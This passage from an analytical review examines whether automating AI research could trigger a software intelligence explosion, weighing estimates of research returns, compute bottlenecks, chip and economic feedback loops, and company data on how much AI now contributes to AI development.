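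After five adjustments, r is close to its starting value only because large corrections happen to offset each other. If capable models were no more useful than efficient ones, the final r would be 0.6. If the loss of ever-larger hardware made no difference, it would be 2.1. Either change is well within the uncertainty of the evidence, and the two results fall on opposite sides of 1. Forethought acknowledges this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and putting the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%.

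Forethought gives a second, separate 60% figure, which is its approximate estimate of the chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. It puts the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. Both forecasts start when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They compare software progress from then on, with no growth in computing, against the recent pace of progress from software and computing together.

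The forecast depends less on r than one might expect. Forethought assumes that full automation immediately makes software research 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and attributes half of recent AI progress to software. At eight times the old pace, a year brings eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of overall AI progress. The median speed-up therefore exceeds the three-year threshold without further acceleration, even if r is exactly 1. With all parameters at their median values, each doubling of software initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the physical limit.

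The speed-up is itself a guess based on a simple economic model and surveys of a few AI researchers. The 60% forecast therefore mainly reflects Forethought's expectation of a large jump when automation arrives, and is only weak evidence that the loop would sustain itself afterwards. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

### Measuring efficiency and capability separately

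All these estimates assume that enough weak AI researchers are equal to a strong one. Tadepalli avoids that assumption for research as a whole by giving efficiency and capability separate returns. Both must exceed 1 for acceleration to last. In his central calculation, the return is 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold, and 3.45 for capability.

The efficiency figure is a ratio of two growth rates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli estimates the growth in efficiency by combining four measurements, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column of the table shows the r that each measurement would give on its own.

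| Measurement | Growth in efficiency per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
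| Weighted combination | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

Only the price data measure the cost of running AI systems, which is what the model requires. They cover a short period and few models, so Tadepalli adds the training figures. Unlike the others, the last measurement leaves out scale-dependent gains, which made up most of the progress in the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. If a loop with fixed computing could make only scale-independent gains, at the historical rate, it would fizzle out almost at once. If this measurement is irrelevant to the cost of running AI, it can be dropped, which raises the combined r to about 1.26.

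Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He uses METR's task collection to estimate how research work divides among tasks of different lengths, and from this he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

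Together, these figures imply that a doubling of cumulative research cuts the human share of the work by a factor of about 2.5. Since the human tasks limit everything else, that raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold, or 3.45 doublings. Actual research gets close to this ceiling only if there is enough efficient AI labour to do all the other tasks.

The 60% figure rests on 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the return on capability drops from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they need little outside context. Much research has none of these features, so the horizon may overstate how quickly AI is taking it over.

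To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing a new value for every input from its plausible range. The return on efficiency fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of the simulations, and the return on capability fell between 0.60 and 8.22 in 95%.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
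| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The number depends on the ranges he chose, and the data come from a period when people did the research. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely limit, because that depends only on which return is lower, not on whether either exceeds 1. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

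Whether progress accelerates depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on any other input. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

The model treats an AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely more efficient at it. If better judgement about which experiments to run produced gains that no amount of ordinary work could match, efficiency would limit progress less than these figures suggest.

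### What the estimates leave uncertain

The choice of research input can change r as much as the choice of efficiency measure. Tadepalli counts staff at leading companies. If he also counted the computing power they use for experiments, which has grown even faster than staff, the return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.80. If he instead counted research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers grow by only about 23% a year, the return would rise to about 4.4.

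There are good arguments for both narrow and broad counts of researchers. A narrow count, such as one of language-model researchers, leaves out the people behind ideas that came from other fields. The transformer, for instance, relies on residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that became popular through work on image recognition. But a broad count includes many people whose work never improves a leading model, and it grows slowly partly because it mixes them with the few whose work does.

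Counting computing also matters because researchers and computing grew together throughout the period behind these estimates, so the data cannot show what either would have achieved alone. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, estimating r from staff numbers attributes to researchers progress that was partly due to chips, and the self-improvement loop would be weaker once the supply of chips stopped growing.

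Tadepalli's data also cover different periods: the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude between sources. The central estimate of r is 1.07, so a 7% error in either growth rate is enough to change whether r exceeds 1.

Even a perfect measurement of past returns might not apply once AI does the research. Economists designed Jones's equation for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply it thousands of times in a short period. With a λ of 0.6, the equation implies that a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the equation doesn't account for this delay.

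AI systems that automate only part of the research may also use up many of the easy discoveries before full automation arrives. In Forethought's example, fully automated research runs 30 times as fast as today's, but earlier systems might already have reached ten times today's pace, leaving fewer discoveries to find. The relevant value of r is the one at full automation, and the historical estimates are likely to be too high for that point unless AI systems are also better than people at finding what is left.

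### Experiments that would measure r better

More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle whether r is above 1, because the main causes of progress all grew at the same time. Experiments could separate their effects.

Training models on each combination of old and new algorithms with old and new data would show how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data. If most of it does, estimates that attribute all of the progress to algorithms are misleading, and the strength of recursive self-improvement depends on whether AI can keep producing better data for its successors.

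Another experiment would give similar research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. Random budgets would help isolate the effect of computing, because in the historical record the groups with the most computing also tend to have the most money and the best-known researchers. If teams with a tenth of the computing found nearly as many improvements as teams with the full amount, recursive software improvement could continue on fixed hardware much more easily than if they found almost none.

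The improvements would also have to work in full-size models. Researchers could test methods in small models first, then try the successful ones in steadily larger models. If small tests reliably identify what works in large models, an AI workforce could do most of its research with little compute. Otherwise, it would have to test every promising idea at full size, which takes far more compute.

A company could also estimate λ for AI researchers directly. It could give the same research problem to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand AI agents, with the same total budget for experiments in each group, and measure how much faster the larger groups progress. Repeating the test as the easy improvements ran out would help to estimate β.

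Better records would also help, and Forethought proposes that AI companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. According to Tadepalli, the most valuable figure would be how quickly the cost of running leading models at a fixed level of performance is falling, and how that rate responds to research effort. Anthropic has already sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot use the ratings to check Tadepalli's estimate.

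Cost is the main obstacle to the experiments. Only a developer of the largest models can test whether a method works in them, and each test uses computing power that the company could otherwise use for its next product.

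## Computing power, experiments and other inputs that the loop does not multiply

AI research needs data, chips to run experiments and, for now, some work that only people can do. Better software does not automatically bring more of these. This weakens the rule that progress accelerates when r is above 1, which assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research. If a shortage of any of these inputs holds research at a fixed level, progress slows even when r is above 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

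### Work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except a ten-day review by people. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so it goes about five times as fast. If AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the review would still take ten days, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

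The limit is this strict only if nothing can make up for a shortage of the slow task. A team that is short of reviewers, for example, might run more automated tests instead. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when no replacement is possible and rises as replacement gets easier. In Tadepalli's model, when σ is below 1, unlimited AI labour can raise research to at most

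(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people could do alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If that share is 90%, the ceiling is tenfold when σ is 0, a hundredfold when σ is 0.5, and about 370-fold when σ is 0.61, his central value. A modest change in σ can therefore matter more than automating several more tasks.

Neither number is well known. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports a lack of data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much they might hold back progress. Even an AI that could do every task would have to run experiments, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power they require.

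### More researchers with the same chips

Economists often describe such limits with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In the usual version, σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. If K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour, and the two have equal weight, then

pace of research = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

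Suppose K, L and the pace all start at 1, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing stays fixed. If σ is 2, the formula becomes the square of (√K + √L)/2, which is 5.5², so research goes about 30 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, it becomes 2/(1/K + 1/L), and research goes only 1.98 times as fast. Another hundredfold increase in labour would raise the pace to about 2,550 if σ is 2, but only to 1.9998 if σ is 0.5.

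| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Most that labour alone can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A thousandfold increase is a realistic case to consider. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs. (Chips that run AI researchers are not available for experiments, however, so a company would have to divide its stock between the two.)

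Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a software explosion, noting that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7 and that a similar value in AI research would end the acceleration early. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that, at that value, software progress could never go more than about six times faster than today. The range of elasticities that economists have estimated for other industries gives a maximum between about twofold and a hundredfold.

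### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity for leading AI companies. They also worked out what it implies for a loop in which AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when r is above 1, as in the simple model.
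- If σ is exactly 1, growth is explosive only when r multiplied by labour's share of research input is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when ideas get easier to find as research advances.

They consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would let a fixed team of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI. The middle case is also demanding. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a computing share of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to a third of their value, below 1.

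Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate σ. Computing has become much cheaper relative to salaries, and a company that can easily use computing in place of people should respond by buying much more of it per employee. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

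The data are rough. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is for research computing. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They fitted two versions of the model. The first treats computing as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and computing replace each other easily. The second treats the input as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models, and gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

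The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing costs half as much but the leading training run uses ten times as much of it, an experiment at a tenth of that run's size costs five times as much as before. Over the same years, companies shifted their research spending from salaries to computing. This shift suggests that computing can replace researchers' labor if the relevant price is that of computing, but that companies cannot do without large experiments if the relevant price is that of an experiment.

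There are good reasons to distrust both results. If computing alone were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The first result also fell from above the threshold of 1 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, though they describe the new figure as qualitatively similar. The second result is more affected by the fixed ratio of one-third, which implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

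Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Besides costly randomised trials, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. The answers would only be opinions, but from people who choose between researchers and computing power every year.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought accepts that a shortage of computing power may eventually limit software progress, but expects this to happen much later than estimates from other industries imply. In the data behind those estimates, the amount of labour per unit of capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply it by many thousands. Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because businesses adapt to the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers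 might reorganise a laboratory in weeks. These are reasons to doubt the low estimates, but they do not show that the elasticity in AI research is high, which depends on what a laboratory could do with abundant labour and the same chips.

AI could run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. There is some evidence for this. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs using scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance improves as its training grows. But it is easier to predict how a familiar method will scale than to recognise a new method that works well only in large models, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments most of the past gains depended on scale. A better way to extrapolate is also a one-off gain. In Whitfill and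 Wu's model, it multiplies the number of useful experiments but doesn't change the conditions for explosive growth, unless AI keeps learning to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests.

Experiments could also become more efficient. If training a model to a given standard takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many tests at that standard. There is strong evidence that training has become more efficient, but it is less clear that tests at a fixed standard remain useful. If experiments must match the standard of the leading models, which improve through the same savings, a laboratory can run no more of them than before.

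Forethought has a good historical reply. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so developers could run fewer experiments near that scale. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This counts against the strictest form of the objection, but the number of researchers and the total computing power for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of the shortage.

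A third possibility is to choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts can. Suppose that one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, and better choices raise this to one in five. The same chips then yield four times as many improvements. But the gain cannot exceed twentyfold, because at that point every experiment succeeds. Further gains would have to come from larger discoveries.

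Forethought adds that smarter researchers may be worth more than a larger number of ordinary ones. It cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, also need few large experiments. Forethought argues that only one of these routes has to work, so the objection holds only if all of them run short of computing power. That is a fair point about whether progress can continue, but the remaining route may offer only small gains.

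Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so the limit is at least about 32 times today's pace. This range rests mainly on Davidson's judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a limit below ten times today's pace is implausible. He expects a shortage of computing to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it would matter sooner, because with a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times faster if σ is 1 but only about ten times faster if σ is 0.83.

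He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective computing power for training could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Chan and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still describe the evidence on computing as mixed.

### Data and tests in the outside world

AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

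Developers have partly replaced this data with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which suits mathematics, programming and parts of AI research. In biology, an experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow, and its results are noisier. A million AI biologists could design better experiments and, with enough laboratories, run more of them at once, but they would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

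The loop could therefore keep improving AI's skill at AI research while AI's knowledge of medicine or engineering grew much more slowly. This would matter less for growth in software efficiency than for the broader claim that every gain in intelligence unlocks a larger one.

### Loops that supply more computing

All these limits on experiments assume a fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two loops that would increase that stock. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

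These loops respond more slowly than software. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the world's stock of AI chips takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues infer from this that making as many chips as already exist could take a year. Building a new factory takes years. They also expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, because its experiments happen in the physical world and much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice. Robots would probably take over chip production last.

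The slower loops may still be stronger. Chip research has had an r of about 5, although this counts spending on equipment as well as the work of researchers. Chip production can grow more simply. If robots can build everything that robot production requires, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. Any improvement in their design then raises output more than proportionally, as long as scarce materials do not become too hard to extract.

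Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% for the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three loops. These figures are their own judgements and leave out regulation and conflict. It makes sense that the chance rises as loops are added, because if σ is below 1, a shortage of chips limits the speed of software research, and more chips raise that limit. An acceleration that stalls for lack of experiments could then resume, though its pace would depend on factories.

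### When technology and money feed back together

More chips also cost money, and better AI could help earn it. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues adds this economic feedback to the technological feedback between research sectors.

A simplified version with partly invented numbers shows how the two kinds of feedback can together outweigh diminishing returns. Suppose the supply of AI labour grows by 10%.

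- AI does all software research, so that research also grows by 10%. With an r of 0.75, software efficiency eventually rises by 7.5%.
- AI does 5% of chip research, so that research grows by about 0.5%. With an r of 5, chips improve by 2.5%.
- AI does 5% of the work in the rest of the economy, so output rises by about 0.5%. If buyers spend a fixed share of output on chips, they buy 0.5% more of them.

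Since better software, better chips and more chips all increase the supply of AI labour, the original 10% leads to about 10.5% more. Dividing by ten gives the condition for explosive growth in this example:

(1 × 0.75) + (0.05 × 5) + 0.05 = 1.05, which is above 1

Software alone would bring the total to only 0.75. Adding chip research raises it to exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth, and the economic feedback pushes it above 1. In a fuller network, where discoveries in one sector also help the others directly, growth is faster than exponential if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links is above 1, as in the earlier example with algorithms and chips.

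This arithmetic helps to explain why, in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 5% automation outside software was enough to produce a singularity within six years. The simulation starts with software research fully automated and does not predict when that will happen.

Automating 5% of chip research can have a large effect only if more AI labour can partly make up for a lack of everything else. In the simplified version, σ is 1, so 10% more AI labour always adds 0.5% to chip research, however much AI labour there already is. If σ is below 1, the contribution shrinks towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant, and the total of 1.05 eventually falls below 1. If the other 95% of the work were indispensable, automating 5% of it could raise chip research by only about 5%. But Chan and colleagues report that, in the same model, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware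 research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

A singularity also requires that returns to research hold up without limit and, by Ord's theorem, that delays shrink towards zero. This is especially hard to believe for the physical part of the loop. If a chip factory takes three years to build, only two rounds of factory building fit into six years.

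## How strong the loop is in AI companies so far

AI companies now use their own models heavily to build the next ones, so their records give more direct evidence about k than fossils or chess programs do. Cunningham and colleagues center their analysis on a "core feedback loop", in which k is how much the next generation's capabilities rise when today's models gain one unit of capability. In September 2026 they tentatively concluded that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger. In November, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two findings are compatible, but both are imprecise.

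### The core feedback loop

The models rely on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop with several links is the product of the elasticities along it.

The simplest model is Jones's research equation with a fixed number of researchers. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, the amount researchers add to it each year changes by (1 − β)%. This is less than 1% as long as ideas get harder to find (β > 0), so the growth rate falls.

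The baseline model adds the capability of AI. Let v be the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and u the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when capability rises by 1%. Progress then accelerates without growing outside inputs if

(1 − β) + u × v > 1

which is the same as u × v > β. This is the earlier condition that λ must exceed β, with u × v in place of λ.

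The more detailed models show how this condition could hold for a time and then fail, or how other loops could make up for a weak core loop.

| What the model adds | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Shortages of people, data or computing | The condition stays the same, but u can fall as an input runs short |
| Narrow and broad capabilities | AI research can accelerate while other skills do not |
| AI that improves only some algorithms | Progress can come in a spurt and then stall |
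| Revenue that pays for chips and data | Economic loops add to the core loop |
| Cheaper running of AI systems | The same chips run more AI researchers, which adds another loop |

What an acceleration would mean depends most on whether it covers narrow or broad capabilities. Only the skills that help with AI research feed back into the loop. Suppose their loop has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of efficiency on broad skills by 0.2%. The total for broad skills is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and progress in them slows. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, in areas such as programming and mathematics where a program can check the answers.

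A spurt occurs when AI speeds up work that can yield only limited gains. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's theoretical top speed, for example, AI can at most make the routine twice as fast. The whole loop might pass the threshold while such gains last, then drop below it.

Economic loops have the opposite effect. Dividing the baseline condition by β gives (u × v)/β > 1. The economic model adds terms to the left-hand side for loops in which extra revenue buys chips and data, so the total can exceed 1 even if no single loop does, as in the earlier example with chip research.

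### A back-of-the-envelope estimate

To put numbers on the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues split u into two parts. Better AI raises research effort, and research effort produces discoveries. The condition becomes

r × e × v > 1

where r is the return to research and e is how much research effort rises with capability.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing behind it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their regression implies that a model gains about 6.5 points when the computing used to train it rises by a factor of 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms). They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more computing, which makes v 6.5.

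Almost no evidence exists for e, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

e > 1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The record suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by four. If the whole of that gain came with the 16 points, then

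e = ln 4/16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. On these figures, each doubling of efficiency leads to a little over half of a further doubling.

The result is sensitive to two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also list an estimate that efficiency across all of AI development grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise r to about 2.1. The table gives the loop's strength for each combination.

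| Gain in research output over the 16 points | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable pair of assumptions passes the threshold, and it takes the staff's own estimates at face value. But the table also shows that small changes would be enough to pass it. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

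The 9% is also an average over a period in which e was probably rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly help at all. One reason for the rise is that companies run much more AI. Older estimates imply that one extra ECI point is worth having 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If running AI accounts for half of a company's research spending, a point adds about 7.5% to 15% to research effort. At 15%, the loop would just about reach the threshold. If a point is worth only 15% more copies, the loop would reach it only if running AI took the entire research budget.

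Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on this share and assumed that it was still small. That assumption may already be out of date. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic passed monthly staff costs in April 2026, and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Those values use the prices that customers pay, cover the whole company, and leave stock awards out of staff costs, so they don't give the share of research spending. They do show that it is rising fast. (The extra use also counts as research input, so r falls unless progress speeds up to match.)

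### AI's share of the work

Whether better AI leads to faster progress depends first on how much of the work AI does, and every figure for this comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared. The listing filing reports that Claude's share of contributions was above 90% for September.

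Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research work beyond coding, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large portions under close direction, but it had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic used AI to make these ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work.

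OpenAI claims to be at a similar stage. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. It had also reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

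These shares are weaker evidence about k than they seem. When AI's share of the code goes from 80% to 90%, people's share halves. That would double the ceiling on research speed if people only had to write the remaining code, but they also choose the problems, judge the results and check Claude's code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

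### What each researcher gets done

Output per person has risen a great deal, but how much depends on the measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives more than 45 times as much code per engineer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

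Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of anyone's time, so they did not add four years' worth of research.

In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI multiplied output by about four. In informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about twelve, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a doubling of output came from a gain of less than 4.5 ECI points, it would pass the 15% threshold. But respondents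 put little effort into their answers, and METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

There is good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had experienced open-source programmers do tasks on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown itself is no longer informative, because today's tools are much stronger than those of early 2025, but the study still shows that programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

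Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the goal and the scoring are fixed, and the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was.

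In a more open test, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the possible improvement in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A laboratory would face the same transfer problem when it tried to build the discovery into its next model, which is the step that counts towards k.

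Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic asked Claude for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude might help catch a researcher's mistakes, but its own decisions would often be worse than the researcher's.

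Running more AI also has limits. METR compared people and agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% speed-up from people cost roughly $2,500. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, when people could still find more. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, with agents quickly stripping the low branches. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where it flattens is unreliable. If the pattern is general, though, a company can't make up for weaker AI researchers simply by running more of them.

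### The pace of progress

The last link is faster improvement in the models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this, because METR's staff saw internal data and the scores of unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

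The gains shrink at each link.

| Link | Measure | Latest figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Volume per engineer, compared with 2024 | over 45 times | Anthropic |
| Output | Staff's estimate, compared with having no AI | about 12 times | Anthropic's staff |
| Progress | Growth of the capability index, compared with its earlier pace | 1.9 times | METR |

The rows have different starting points, so their ratios are approximate. Jones's equation predicts part of the shrinkage. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, nearly doubling the pace takes about 2.9 times the research effort. That would still leave most of the twelvefold gain unexplained, so either the staff greatly overestimate their output or much of it goes into work that doesn't improve the models.

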